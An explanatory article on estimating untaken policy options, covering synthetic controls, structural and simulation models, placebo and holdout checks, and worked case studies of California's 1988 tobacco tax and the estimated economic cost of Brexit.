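# Estimating what an untaken policy would have done: synthetic controls, structural models and simulation

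## What an untaken option would have led to, and how it is estimated

Policy evaluation is the branch of economics and statistics that measures what difference a decision made. When a state raises its tobacco tax, a hospital adopts a new treatment or a firm reorganises its warehouses, whether the decision was good depends on what would have happened otherwise. An untaken option is a choice that was available but that nobody made, so nobody observed its outcome. Evaluators have to estimate what that outcome would have been, and the result is called a counterfactual estimate.

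### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. A person, firm or country would have outcome Y(A) under option A and Y(B) under option B. The effect of A relative to B is the difference, Y(A) − Y(B). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference", a name still in use.

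A textbook passage, *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of Joyce, a patient who lives another four years on the standard treatment but would have lived only one more with a new kind of surgery. The surgery would have shortened her life by three years. Her doctors see only the four years and cannot tell from that alone whether they chose well.

Holland described two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that something stays constant, for instance that laboratory equipment would give the same reading today as it gave yesterday under the same conditions, and use yesterday's reading in place of the missing one. Or a researcher can estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single case, by comparing people who receive the treatment with people who do not, as in a randomised trial. Both approaches depend on assumptions that nobody can test directly. The second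 is also of limited use for large public decisions, because governments can rarely assign a national policy to countries at random, and the question is usually about one country.

### How estimation error enters an adviser's score

The same gap opens when someone wants to grade advice. Suppose that an adviser recommended A and the decision-maker chose B. The advice was good if A would have turned out better, so the natural score is:

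score = estimated Y(A) − observed Y(B)

Adding and subtracting the true value of Y(A) splits this into two parts:

score = [true Y(A) − observed Y(B)] + [estimated Y(A) − true Y(A)]

The first bracket is what the evaluator wants to know. The second is the error of the estimate, which enters the score in full because Y(B) is observed rather than produced by the same model.

Suppose an adviser recommends training scheme A to a ministry, but the ministry runs scheme B instead, and 60,000 trainees find work. Under scheme A, 63,000 would have found work, but nobody can know this.

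| Estimate for scheme A | Observed result of scheme B | Score of the advice | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63,000 (correct) | 60,000 | +3,000 | 0 |
| 66,000 | 60,000 | +6,000 | +3,000 |
| 58,000 | 60,000 | −2,000 | −5,000 |

An estimate that is 5 per cent too high doubles the adviser's score, and one that is 8 per cent too low makes good advice look bad. Small errors in the estimate cause much larger errors in the score because the differences between serious options tend to be small compared with the outcome itself.

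Averaging over many decisions reduces random error but not bias. If a model overestimates how well schemes like A would have done, it raises the score of every adviser who recommended one and was overruled. Bias also affects the score when the decision-maker follows the advice. The evaluator then subtracts an estimate of the rejected option's result from the observed result, so an overestimate lowers the adviser's score.

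### Three families of method

A synthetic control is a weighted average of comparison cases, drawn from a set called the donor pool. The analyst chooses weights that make the average resemble the affected case before the policy, then uses the same average to estimate what would have happened to that case without the policy. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, illustrates the method with the German reunification of 1990. No single country closely resembled West Germany, but a mixture did: Austria with a weight of 0.42, the United States with 0.22, Japan with 0.16, Switzerland with 0.11 and the Netherlands with 0.09. In the decade before reunification, GDP per head averaged $15,802 in this mixture, compared with $15,809 in West Germany and $13,669 in a plain average of 16 industrialised countries. After 1990, West Germany's GDP per head fell below the mixture's, and the gap is the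 estimated loss due to reunification.

The estimate is biased if the policy also affects the comparison cases, which is called a spillover. If reunification diverted West German demand and investment from Austria to East Germany, Austrian growth suffered too. The synthetic West Germany would then be poorer than it should have been, and the method would understate the loss. Abadie points out that neighbours make attractive comparison cases because the same regional shocks hit them, but they are also the places that a policy next door is most likely to affect. An analyst can drop them from the donor pool and see how much worse the match becomes, or keep them and work out the direction of the bias.

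A structural model is a model of how people or firms decide. *Structural Modelling in Policymaking* (Attansio and Blair, 2018) describes it as a set of equations for what people want, what they know, what constrains them and how they interact. The people in the model need not be perfectly rational, but the researcher must specify what drives their behaviour. For example, a city that has never charged drivers to cross its bridge might want to know what a £5 toll would have done to traffic. Commuters there already choose between a slow, cheap bus and a fast, expensive train, so a researcher can use those choices to estimate how much they would pay to save ten minutes. The researcher then adds £5 to the cost of driving and solves the model again. This works only if commuters value their time the same after the toll is introduced.

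A simulation model runs a process forward, step by step, under a chosen policy. For the toll, a program would release cars onto a map of the road network minute by minute, let queues form, and count how many cars reach the other side. Epidemic models similarly calculate tomorrow's cases from today's cases and the rate at which people meet. The analyst changes one rule, runs the model again, and takes the difference between the runs as the effect. Simulation overlaps with structural modelling, since researchers also simulate behaviour from a structural model once they have estimated it. But a simulation may not explain why people act as they do. The analyst then needs an estimate from another source of how many drivers a toll would deter, and the result can be no more accurate than that estimate.

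A learned model, such as a neural network, can also do any of this work. Its behaviour comes from fitting it to data, not from rules that someone wrote down. It may predict how a patient responds to a drug or how a warehouse responds to a new plan. When evaluators use one to score an adviser's recommendation, it acts as a learned judge. Anyone who knows the Austrian economy can object to the weight of 0.42, and a transport economist can dispute an estimate of what ten minutes are worth. A neural network is harder to inspect because it has a very large number of parameters, few of which mean anything on their own, so a critic has to rely mostly on testing its outputs.

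### Options that others have tried, and options that nobody has

The family of methods an evaluator can use depends heavily on what the untaken option was. Often it was no policy at all. When a state raises its tobacco tax, for example, cigarette sales in states that left their taxes alone are evidence of what would have happened without the increase. The difficulty is finding states similar enough to compare. The same reasoning applies when the untaken option is a policy that another place adopted, but the evaluator must then assume that the policy would have had the same results in both places, an assumption economists discuss as external validity.

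If nobody has tried a policy, no donor pool contains it, and more data on existing policies will not add it. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, treats forecasting the effects of interventions without historical precedent as a separate problem and argues that it requires structural models. In his view, programme evaluation, which compares treated with untreated groups, can assess such policies only through demonstration programmes that deliberately try them out. Todd and Wolpin (2023) report that advocates of structural modelling make the same complaint, that comparisons cannot inform a government about a programme before it starts or about designs that differ from the one it adopted. Todd and Wolpin themselves argue for combining the two approaches.

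Attansio and Blair note that a trial may be unethical or too dangerous to run, and that there may be more candidate policies than anyone could test. A small trial can also miss effects that appear only at scale. For example, a training scheme for a whole region may push down local wages, which a trial with a few hundred people would not show.

An adviser who recommends doing nothing, or copying a neighbour, can be graded partly on observed outcomes, while one who proposes a new policy has to be graded almost entirely on a model's estimates. The evidence for or against advice therefore gets weaker as the advice gets more original.

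### Four checks on an estimate

Nobody can hold a counterfactual estimate up against the outcome that it stands for. What evaluators can do is test the method where an answer is available, or look for outside evidence that bears on the estimate. Four checks are worth most:

1. placebo tests;
2. holdout experiments;
3. agreement between independent methods; and
4. later deployment of the untaken option.

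A placebo test applies the method to a case or a date with no policy, where the true effect is zero and any estimated effect is error. In one version, described by Abadie, the analyst pretends that German reunification happened in 1980 and builds the synthetic control accordingly. The synthetic West Germany still tracks the real one through the 1980s, and the gap opens only around the true date. In another version, the analyst treats each country in the donor pool as if it had been the one to reunify and compares the resulting false effects with the West German one. With 16 donor countries, this comparison can give only limited evidence, because even if West Germany shows the largest effect, chance alone would put it first one time in 17, or about 6 per cent of the time. A placebo test also cannot detect an unrelated shock that struck the affected place just as the policy began.

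A holdout experiment tests an estimation method against the result of a randomised trial. Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, review the best-known example, which the economist Robert LaLonde published in 1986. He used a trial of the National Supported Work programme, an American labour-market scheme of the 1970s. The trial found that the programme raised earnings by about $900 a year, according to a talk that Imbens and Xu gave in 2026 under the same title. LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with people from two public surveys and tried to recover the known effect with the statistical methods of the day. Those methods could not recover it systematically. Methods have improved since, and structural modellers now run a similar test by fitting a model to one group in a trial and predicting the behaviour of the other. Passing such a test is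 good evidence that a method works for the programme and population in the trial, but weaker evidence that it works for less similar ones.

Agreement between independent methods is useful because different methods fail for different reasons. Spillovers can bias a synthetic control, and a wrong assumption about preferences can bias a structural model. If both give a similar figure, it is badly wrong only if two unrelated errors happen to coincide. But two models trained on the same hospital records may agree because both reproduce the same flaw in those records, and their agreement then adds little.

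Later deployment is the most direct of the four, because someone eventually adopts the option and its results can be observed. It is also rare, and it never fully settles the original question, because the option is adopted in a different year and under different conditions. The results are most informative when the estimate was published before them. Abadie notes that analysts can calculate and publish the weights of a synthetic control before the outcomes exist, which stops them from trying different donor pools, matching variables or time windows until they like the answer.

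### Why a good fit to the past is not a fifth check

Reports on counterfactual estimates often lead with a chart in which the model follows the historical record closely. A close fit is necessary, and Abadie advises against using a synthetic control where no weighted average comes near the affected case. He also treats a close match over a long period as a sign that bias is low. Over a short period, however, a mixture of unsuitable countries can match the affected country's income by chance. Income reflects both lasting characteristics and passing shocks, and the mixture's shocks can happen to make up for the difference in characteristics. Those shocks do not recur after the policy, so the match breaks down. Statisticians call this over-fitting, and the risk grows with the number of donors available.

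Some methods fit the past by construction. Abadie shows that ordinary linear regression can reproduce the affected case's characteristics perfectly even when the comparison cases look nothing like it, because it allows negative weights and so extrapolates beyond the data. In the German example, it gave negative weights to Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain. A perfect fit of this kind doesn't show whether the estimate is right. The 1980 placebo test also uses historical data, but it is better evidence because the method has to predict years that weren't used to choose the weights.

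The difficulty is greater with untried options because, as Attansio and Blair acknowledge, many different models can often explain the same observed pattern. If fares and fuel prices in the bridge example had hardly moved in the years on record, a model in which commuters care a great deal about money would fit those years well, and so would a model in which they barely notice it. The first would predict that a £5 toll empties the bridge, and the second that traffic stays the same. The historical record would give no reason to prefer either model.

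## California's tobacco tax: a synthetic control step by step

In November 1988 California's voters passed Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes from January 1989 and earmarked the revenue for health programmes and anti-smoking education. Cigarette sales per head more than halved over the following decade, but they had been falling since the late 1970s and would presumably have kept falling without the law. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimated how far they would have fallen without it. Statisticians have tried new methods on the same data ever since, so the case shows both how a synthetic control works and how much the estimate depends on the analyst's choices.

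The untaken option was to leave tobacco policy roughly as it stood, so the estimate covers everything that Proposition 99 set in motion. The state initially spent more than $100 million a year on anti-tobacco projects, and by 2000 Californian cities and towns had passed about 140 laws making restaurants smoke-free. An official therefore can't use the estimate to find out what a 25-cent tax would do by itself.

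### Donor states and matching variables

The outcome is the number of cigarette packs sold per head each year from 1970 to 2000, which gives 19 years before the policy and 12 after it. The donors have to stand in for a California without a large tobacco programme, so Abadie and colleagues removed every state that adopted something similar before 2000. Massachusetts, Arizona, Oregon and Florida had introduced statewide programmes, and Alaska, Hawaii, Maryland, Michigan, New Jersey, New York and Washington had raised their cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents. They also excluded the District of Columbia, leaving 38 states. Some of those had raised their taxes by smaller amounts, which would reduce sales in the synthetic California and make the estimated effect too small.

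They then chose seven variables on which the synthetic California should resemble the real one. Three were cigarette sales per head in 1975, 1980 and 1988. The others were the retail price of cigarettes, income per head, the share of the population aged 15 to 24, and beer consumption per head, each averaged over several years in the 1980s.

### Finding the weights

The donor states' weights may not be negative and must sum to one, so the synthetic California can never rise above the highest donor or fall below the lowest. A computer searches for the weights that minimise the total mismatch:

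mismatch = sum over the seven variables of v × (California's value − weighted average of donors' values)²

The number v sets how much a mismatch on that variable matters. Choosing the seven values of v takes a second step. For each candidate set, the computer finds the best state weights and checks how closely the resulting average tracks California's cigarette sales over the whole period from 1970 to 1988. It keeps the set with the smallest mean squared error, the average of the squared yearly gaps. Abadie describes an alternative that guards better against over-fitting, in which the analyst calculates the state weights from the first part of the period and chooses the values of v whose weights best predict sales in the second.

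Five states received positive weights: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069). Their weighted average was much closer to California than the average of all 38 states was.

| Variable | California | Synthetic California | Average of 38 donor states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packs sold per head, 1975 | 127.10 | 126.99 | 132.81 |
| Packs sold per head, 1980 | 120.20 | 120.43 | 136.58 |
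| Packs sold per head, 1988 | 90.10 | 91.62 | 114.20 |
| Retail price per pack (cents) | 89.42 | 89.41 | 87.27 |
| Share aged 15 to 24 (%) | 17.40 | 17.40 | 17.29 |
| Beer per head (gallons) | 24.28 | 24.20 | 23.75 |
| Income per head (logarithm) | 10.08 | 9.86 | 9.86 |

Income is the exception, with a difference of 0.22 in logarithms, which means that real Californians were about 25 per cent richer than synthetic ones. The second step gave income a very small v because it added little to the prediction of cigarette sales once the other six variables were included. That may not reassure every reader, but they can see the mismatch in the table.

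### The estimated fall in sales

Sales in the real and the synthetic California stay close together until 1988 and then separate. Abadie and colleagues estimate that the gap averaged almost 20 packs per head a year from 1989 to 2000, a fall of roughly 25 per cent. The gap was 24 packs in 1997 and about 26 in 2000. An earlier regression study by Fichtenberg and Glantz had estimated only 14 packs for 1997, probably in part because it compared California with the rest of the country, including states that had by then copied the policy.

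The estimates for 1999 and 2000, the last two years of the sample, mix the effects of two taxes. McClelland and Gault (2017), in *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool to Understand State Policy*, point out that Californians approved another measure, Proposition 10, at the end of 1998, and that it added 50 cents a pack from 1999. An increase of that size would have disqualified any donor state. The estimate of 24 packs for 1997 predates the second tax, so it is safer to quote.

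Spillovers such as cross-border shopping could also exaggerate the estimated effect, because the sales figures come from tax records and a pack that a Californian buys in Nevada counts as a Nevadan sale. California had about 25 times as many people as Nevada in 1990. If every Californian had bought one pack a year in Nevada, Nevada's sales per head would have risen by about 25 packs. Because Nevada has a weight of 0.234, the synthetic California's sales per head would have risen by almost six packs. Abadie and colleagues cite studies suggesting that long distances kept such purchases low. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) re-estimated the effect allowing for extra purchases in the neighbouring states and found it virtually unchanged. If anti-smoking sentiment also spread from California to the donor states, it lowered sales there and made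 the estimated effect smaller than the true one.

### California's rank among 39 states

Abadie and colleagues checked whether chance alone could produce such a gap by running a placebo test on each of the 38 donor states, with California moved into the donor pool.

Some of these placebo runs are useless. New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per head than any other donor in every year before 1988, so no average of other states can reproduce its sales. Its mean squared error before the policy was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California and a median of about 6 for the donors. A large gap for New Hampshire after 1988 would therefore not be evidence about the law's effect. The researchers' first solution was to discard badly matched states, keeping only the 19 donors whose error was no more than twice California's. California showed the largest fall of the remaining 20 states, which would happen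 by chance 5 per cent of the time.

That approach requires a cut-off, and a different cut-off gives a different comparison group. Their preferred measure avoids the cut-off by dividing each state's mean squared error after 1988 by its error before. For California the ratio was about 130, as the typical yearly gap grew from less than two packs before the law to about 20 afterwards. This was the highest ratio among the 39 states, which would have a probability of 1/39, or 0.026, under random assignment. Proposition 99 was not assigned at random, so the figure is better read as a ranking than as the probability that the law had no effect.

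The ranking is less secure than the estimate. *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method* (2019) corrected for the tendency of unusual values to return towards the average. The estimated fall hardly changed, at 20.8 packs, but the probability rose from 1/39 to 4/39, above the usual 5 per cent threshold. *Robust Synthetic Control* (2017), which first filters noise out of the donor series, found that California was the clearest outlier only until about 1995.

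### Why a long match can remove hidden differences

Seven variables can't capture everything that makes Californians smoke less. The case for synthetic controls is that matching past sales over many years also matches traits that nobody has measured. Abadie and colleagues make the argument with a factor model, which splits a state's sales without the policy into four parts:

sales = national trend + effect of observed traits + (yearly forces × hidden traits) + noise

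The same forces affect every state each year, but states respond to them differently. Suppose the hidden trait is how readily people react to health news. For each point a state scores on this trait, sales fall by five packs in a year of alarming news and by one pack in a quiet year. California scores 3. A mixture of states that scores 2 will sell five more packs than California in the alarming year and one more in the quiet year. A mixture that scores 3 will match California in both years, even though nobody knows the scores. The more the years vary, the harder it is for a mixture with the wrong score to match California's sales in all of them.

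Noise weakens the argument, because random errors can also make a mixture match California by chance. Abadie and colleagues prove that, if the match is exact, the bias stays below a limit that approaches zero as the history gets longer. When the history is long, this limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years, so quadrupling the years halves it. The limit rises with the amount of noise, the number of hidden traits and the number of donors.

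Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida (2022), in *Synthetic Controls in Action*, simulated the problem with 19 donors and 20 periods of history. Only one donor responded to the same underlying force as the treated case, so it should have received all the weight. It received less than half the weight when the noise was twice as large as the shocks to that force, and almost all of it when the noise was a quarter as large.

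A poor match is harder to fix when the treated state lies outside the range of its donors. If the donors sell 110 and 90 packs and the treated state sells 120, the closest weighted average uses only the first donor and is still ten packs too low. *A Relaxation Approach to Synthetic Control* (Liao, Shi and Zheng, 2025) cites earlier theoretical work showing that, with an imperfect match and a fixed number of donors, the estimate remains biased no matter how many years of data are available.

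The argument also requires the forces that affect smoking after the policy to resemble those before it. If a trait made no difference to smoking until 1990, matching on sales from the 1970s and 1980s cannot detect it. *Synthetic Interventions* (2020) proposes a related estimator with a test for this condition, and the California data clearly fail it, with a test statistic of 1.64 against a threshold of 0.15. The test was designed for that estimator, but synthetic controls rely on a similar assumption.

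### Two perfect matches with different answers

Even an exact match may not settle the result. In the following example the policy starts in year 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated case | 100 | 96 | 92 | 80 |
| Donor A | 110 | 105 | 100 | 95 |
| Donor B | 90 | 87 | 84 | 81 |
| Half A, half B | 100 | 96 | 92 | 88 |
| Donor C | 100 | 96 | 92 | 84 |

An analyst with donors A and B gives each a weight of one half. The average matches the first three years exactly and predicts 88 for the fourth, so the estimated effect is 80 − 88 = −8. An analyst who uses donor C alone also gets a perfect match, but the estimated effect is 80 − 84 = −4. With all three donors in the pool, any combination that gives A and B equal weights fits the first three years perfectly, and the estimated effect can be anything from −8 to −4. Software will still report a single set of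 weights, which may depend on where its search began.

This happens when the treated case lies within the range of its donors, which is where an analyst wants it to be. Liao and colleagues note that it is a particular risk when donors outnumber years of history, and California had 38 donors and 19 years. In the 2010 study, though, no average of the donors matched California exactly on all seven variables. Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida show that in this situation, once the analyst has fixed the importance of each variable, there is normally only one best set of weights, and it includes few states.

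In *Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty*, Koo and Guo (2026) propose collecting all the sets of weights that fit the data from before the policy, instead of picking one. They calculate the effect that each set implies and report the resulting interval of plausible effects. Their single estimate is the point in the interval closest to zero, which is −4 in the example. If the true weights are in the collection, this estimate can't have the wrong sign or exaggerate the effect. The analyst can also widen the collection to allow for a change in how the treated case relates to its donors after the policy, but has to decide by how much. The problem also occurs with real data. When Koo and Guo made small changes to the data from the first synthetic control study, on terrorism in the Basque Country, the method selected substantially different regions.

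### How far the analyst's choices move the result

The later data are usually available from the start, so analysts can seldom publish their weights before the outcomes exist, and they can try several specifications before deciding which to report. In *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018) measured how much this could matter. They simulated data in which the policy had no effect and applied seven common specifications that differed only in the pre-policy outcomes used for matching. One used every pre-policy year, others used only odd years, even years or the first half of the period, and another used just the first, middle and last years.

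A 5 per cent test should report a false effect 5 per cent of the time. With 12 periods of history, the chance that at least one of the seven specifications did so was as high as 14 per cent, so an analyst free to choose among them can nearly triple the rate of false findings. Seven unrelated tests would have given about 30 per cent, which shows that the specifications agree to some extent. Extending the history to 400 periods lowered the figure only to about 13 per cent, mainly because of the specifications that used only a few past outcomes or their mean, which also gave more weight to the wrong donors.

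The California study matched on past outcomes from three of 19 years, a approach that Ferman and colleagues advise against. McClelland and Gault, however, recommend using a small number of past outcomes that follow the trend, because using all of them makes the other matching variables irrelevant, as Kaul and co-authors had shown. An analyst can therefore find respectable support for either choice. Ferman and colleagues suggest reporting several specifications and combining them into one test, which removes the incentive to search for a favourable one.

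Two analysts with the same data and variables may also get different synthetic controls because their software has different defaults. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026) explain in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* that the standard package determines the importance of each variable differently in R and Stata. In R, it runs the two-step search described above by default. In Stata, it takes the values of v from a regression and searches only for the state weights, unless the user asks for the full procedure.

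Categories cause a similar difficulty. If an analyst matches states on the shares of their workers in three industries, the shares sum to 100 per cent, so one is usually left out. The choice of which one doesn't affect the predictions of an ordinary regression, but in a synthetic control it changes how much importance the regression step assigns to everything else. In a worked example by Pickett and colleagues, an unrelated variable received 28, 46 or 25 per cent of the total importance, depending on which category the analyst left out. In their simulations, calibrated to data on Alaska's annual payments to residents, such decisions were not harmless, and analysts could not settle them by choosing whichever version fitted the past best.

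The California estimate has held up under most of this re-examination. Abadie and colleagues added unemployment, poverty, crime and other characteristics to the matching variables, and the estimate barely changed. *Synthetic Control* (2026) recalculated the weights exactly, rather than with the usual approximate search, and obtained an almost identical effect. *A L-infinity Norm Synthetic Control Approach* (2025) compared several ways of choosing weights and found a fall in sales with all of them, but notes that some of the selected states are far from California and hard to justify as comparisons. *An alternative to synthetic control for models with many covariates under sparsity* (2020) found a somewhat larger fall than the original. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. But California is an easy case, with smooth data, a large effect and a close match, and a method that is stable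 here may not be stable with a shorter or noisier history.

### Variants, and the lack of a trial to test them against

The oldest alternative to synthetic control, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Before 1988 Californians bought 22.5 fewer packs a year than the national average, and ten years later they bought 40.4 fewer, so the gap grew by about 18 packs. Attributing that growth to the law assumes the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, but it had already been widening for a decade. In the factor model, difference-in-differences accounts for hidden traits only if their effects are the same every year.

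Synthetic difference-in-differences combines the two ideas. It weights the donor states so that their trend runs parallel to California's, without requiring the same level, and gives more weight to the earlier years that most resemble the years after the policy. Arkhangelsky and four co-authors introduced the method in 2021 and estimated an average fall of 15.6 packs a year on the California data, compared with 19.6 for the synthetic control and 27.3 for plain difference-in-differences. The plain difference-in-differences estimate is so high because it uses the average gap since 1970 as its baseline, and in the early 1970s Californians bought about as many cigarettes as other Americans. The combined method's estimate is a fifth lower than the synthetic control's, a larger change than most of the re-analyses above produced.

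Augmented synthetic control corrects for imperfect matches. If the synthetic state sold two packs too many before the policy, the analyst uses a regression across the donors to predict how much of that difference would have persisted, and subtracts it. The correction can remove bias, but it is equivalent to allowing some negative weights, so it brings back the extrapolation the original method ruled out.

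LaLonde used a randomised trial to judge methods for estimating the effects of job training, but a trial with only one treated state would not reliably decide between the methods here. Even if a government chose the state by lottery, Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida observe, that state might differ so much from the others that a simple comparison after the draw would be badly biased. Researchers mostly test synthetic controls on simulated data, where they set the true effect themselves, or on places that had no policy. Simulations are useful only to the extent that they resemble the real case, and the simulated data often come from the same factor model that justifies the method.

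### Forecasting networks in place of the weighted average

An analyst can also predict what California's sales would have been without using an average. *Forecasting Algorithms for Causal Inference with Panel Data* (2022) proposes SyNBEATS, which uses a neural network designed for forecasting. The study tests it on the tobacco data by leaving California out, pretending that one of the other 38 states introduced a tax in 1989, and comparing the network's prediction for that year with the actual sales. This is a fair test of accuracy as long as California is no harder to predict than the other states, which isn't obvious, since the pool includes New Hampshire and California sold fewer cigarettes than most states.

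A network may well predict better than a weighted average of five states, since it can pick up delays and curved relationships that an average can't represent. But it doesn't give each state a single weight, so the reader can't work out how far an error in Nevada's sales would shift the result. The analyst can retrain the network without Nevada, but the new network may differ in other ways, so the change in its prediction doesn't isolate Nevada's contribution. The network's prediction also isn't guaranteed to stay within the range of the donor states, as the weighted average is.

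Pre-trained forecasters add a problem that placebo tests can't detect. These are networks already fitted to a very large collection of time series, so that they can predict a new series with little or no further training. American cigarette sales up to 2000 are public and may be in that collection. A forecaster that had memorised them would predict sales in the 38 placebo states extremely well. For California, it would tend to reproduce the actual sales under Proposition 99, which would shrink the law's estimated effect towards zero.

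## Brexit: ten years of comparison with a synthetic Britain

On 23 June 2016 British voters chose, by 51.9 to 48.1 per cent, to leave the European Union. The country left on 31 January 2020 and kept its old trading terms until the end of that year. Since then it has been outside the single market and the customs union, trading with the EU under an agreement that avoids tariffs. Economists have estimated several times how large the British economy would be if the country had stayed, mostly with synthetic controls, and the later estimates cover a much longer period. Few outside events disturbed cigarette sales in the 12 years after California's tobacco law, whereas the years since the referendum include a pandemic and an energy crisis.

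### How the estimated loss grew

Born, Müller and colleagues (2019), in *The Costs of Economic Nationalism*, estimated that the vote had reduced British output by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent by the end of 2018, before any trade rule had changed. Much of that loss came from people lowering their expectations of growth. John Springford of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, used a similar model in CER (2023) and estimated a loss of 5.5 per cent by the second quarter of 2022. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, put the loss at 6 to 8 per cent by 2025. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, quoted the higher figure in a lecture in March, according to ThinkScotland's *Three reasons why you should never trust a doppelganger* (2026), which disputes the figure.

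This rising series doesn't show that the early estimates were too low. They refer to different dates, and the damage may have grown. But other things happened in the meantime, and a comparison between countries counts those as well:

estimated loss = true loss + unrelated growth in the comparison countries − unrelated growth in Britain

"Unrelated" growth is growth that Brexit did not affect and that the pattern before 2016 gave no reason to expect. Differences from such growth had two and a half years to build up before the 2018 estimate, and almost nine before the 2025 one.

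Bloom and colleagues have also revised their abstract. In the version online in June 2026, the estimated loss of GDP is still 6 to 8 per cent, but it now applies to the end of 2025. The original data ended in the first quarter of that year. The estimated loss of investment is now 12 to 13 per cent, down from 12 to 18. The 18 came from the comparison with other countries, so that comparison now gives a figure at least five points lower.

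### Five ways of weighting the other countries

Bloom and colleagues compare British GDP per head with that of up to 33 countries: the 27 remaining EU members, the United States, Canada, Japan, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. They see no best way to combine these countries, so they use five methods and average the results.

| Scheme | What determines a country's weight | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
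| Unweighted | Nothing; all count equally | Near the top of the range |
| GDP | Size of its economy | In between |
| Gravity | Size of its economy divided by its distance from Britain | Lowest |
| Trade | How much it trades with Britain | In between |
| Synthetic control | How much it helps to match Britain before the vote | Near the top of the range |

The five estimates range from 6 to 10 per cent and average 8. The synthetic control's weights come from 41 quarters of data, from 2006 to early 2016, and are chosen to match Britain on GDP per head, openness to trade, investment, education and industry's share of output. The United States receives 61.4 per cent of the weight, Estonia and Greece about a tenth each, and Italy 6.7 per cent. Ireland, Latvia, Iceland and Hungary share the remaining 11.5 per cent, while France and Germany receive none. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that such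 weights often depend on the period and the exact assumptions, so they added the other four schemes.

Averaging reduces the effect of one unusual set of weights, but it can't remove an error that the schemes share, and these five use the same British figures and the same pool of countries. The range from 6 to 10 shows how much the estimate varies across five reasonable schemes, not its statistical margin of error, and an analyst could choose other schemes.

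When Bloom and colleagues ran placebo tests on the other countries, Britain was at the bottom of the range for GDP and investment, though less clearly for employment and productivity. This is good evidence that Britain did unusually badly, but not that Brexit was the reason.

### American growth, the pandemic and energy prices

Because the United States has a weight of 0.614, it largely determines how the synthetic Britain grows. Suppose American GDP per head rose by three extra points after 2016 for reasons that would not have affected Britain. The synthetic Britain would gain 0.614 × 3 = 1.8 points, and the estimated loss from Brexit would rise by about as much. In the unweighted scheme, where the United States is one country in 33, the same boom would add only 0.1 points. Averaging the five schemes therefore reduces the error. The synthetic control would add less than 0.4 points to the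 average, although the GDP-weighted scheme would also add to it because the American economy is so large.

The main dispute is over how much American growth came from causes that Britain would not have shared. Julian Jessop, an economist who has written for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, attributes the American lead to cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and the AI boom. In *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, he calls the United States the real outlier of the period. Hiru News' *Brexit cost 6% of UK economy, Bank of England data suggests*, a reprint of a BBC report, gives Bloom's reply that Britain was growing fast before the vote and could at least partly have kept up with the United States. That is plausible for growth from new technology, which British firms can also adopt, but less so for growth from cheap American gas. The synthetic control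 adds 61.4 per cent of any American boom to its estimate of British growth without Brexit, whatever the boom's cause. If Britain would really have gained one point from a three-point American boom, the method would overstate the loss by 0.8 points.

The energy crisis of 2022 also inflates the estimated cost of Brexit. If it had cost Britain and every European donor 2 per cent of GDP and the United States nothing, the synthetic Britain, which is 38.6 per cent European, would have lost 0.8 per cent. The other 1.2 points of Britain's loss would then appear as a cost of Brexit.

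To reduce distortion from the pandemic, Bloom and colleagues smooth over 2020 in some of their analysis and concentrate on the end of the period, when only the pandemic's lasting effects could still affect the comparison. This deals with the timing of lockdowns but not with permanent differences between countries, and they accept that comparisons between countries can't entirely separate Brexit from the pandemic. They note that differences in government budgets could also have affected growth.

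Spillovers, by contrast, probably make the estimated loss too small, because Brexit also made trade with Britain more expensive for its neighbours. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the gravity scheme, which gives large weights to nearby countries, yields the lowest estimate. The effect on the synthetic control should be modest, because EU members make up only 35.6 per cent of it. Even if Brexit reduced each member's GDP by 1 per cent, the estimate would be about 0.4 points too low.

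### France and Germany as the alternative

Jessop notes that the British economy has grown by about 12 per cent since 2016, and that another 8 per cent would have put its growth above that of every G7 economy except the United States. He considers that possible but unlikely. He also compares Britain's GDP per head with that of France and Germany, which he regards as more obvious benchmarks than Estonia or Greece. Britain did slightly worse than France and slightly better than Germany, so the estimated loss disappears in this comparison. Springford (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit, Nine Years On*, also finds no effect when he compares Britain with France and Germany or with the G7 average, although he thinks Brexit has been costly.

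A sixth scheme that used only France and Germany would lower the average from 8 per cent to about 6.7 per cent. But using only those two countries is no more neutral than including the United States. Germany lost its supply of cheap Russian gas, and both countries are close enough to Britain to suffer from Brexit themselves. Removing the United States because it had good luck, while keeping Germany despite its bad luck, biases the estimate towards zero. Everyone in this argument also chose their comparators after seeing how those countries had done.

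Graham Gudgin, an economist at Policy Exchange and Cambridge, found a related inconsistency in Springford's model. The Centre for European Reform had previously dropped countries hit by shocks unrelated to Brexit, citing the American fiscal expansions as its key example, but its June 2022 report used the United States as a comparator for GDP. The report also used different countries for GDP, investment and trade, which gives an analyst more room to reach a preferred result.

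When Springford presented his estimate of 5.5 per cent to a panel, Gudgin told him to withdraw it and called the costs negligible. Jessop thought they were around 1 per cent, and Jonathan Portes, an economist at King's College London who accepts that Brexit has been costly, said about 2.5 per cent. In a 2023 review of the evidence, Portes found that trade had developed broadly as economists predicted and investment somewhat worse, while the effect on immigration was much less negative than expected and perhaps positive. He also rejected Gudgin's critique of the synthetic control as theoretically unconvincing, so his lower estimate doesn't mean he rejects the method.

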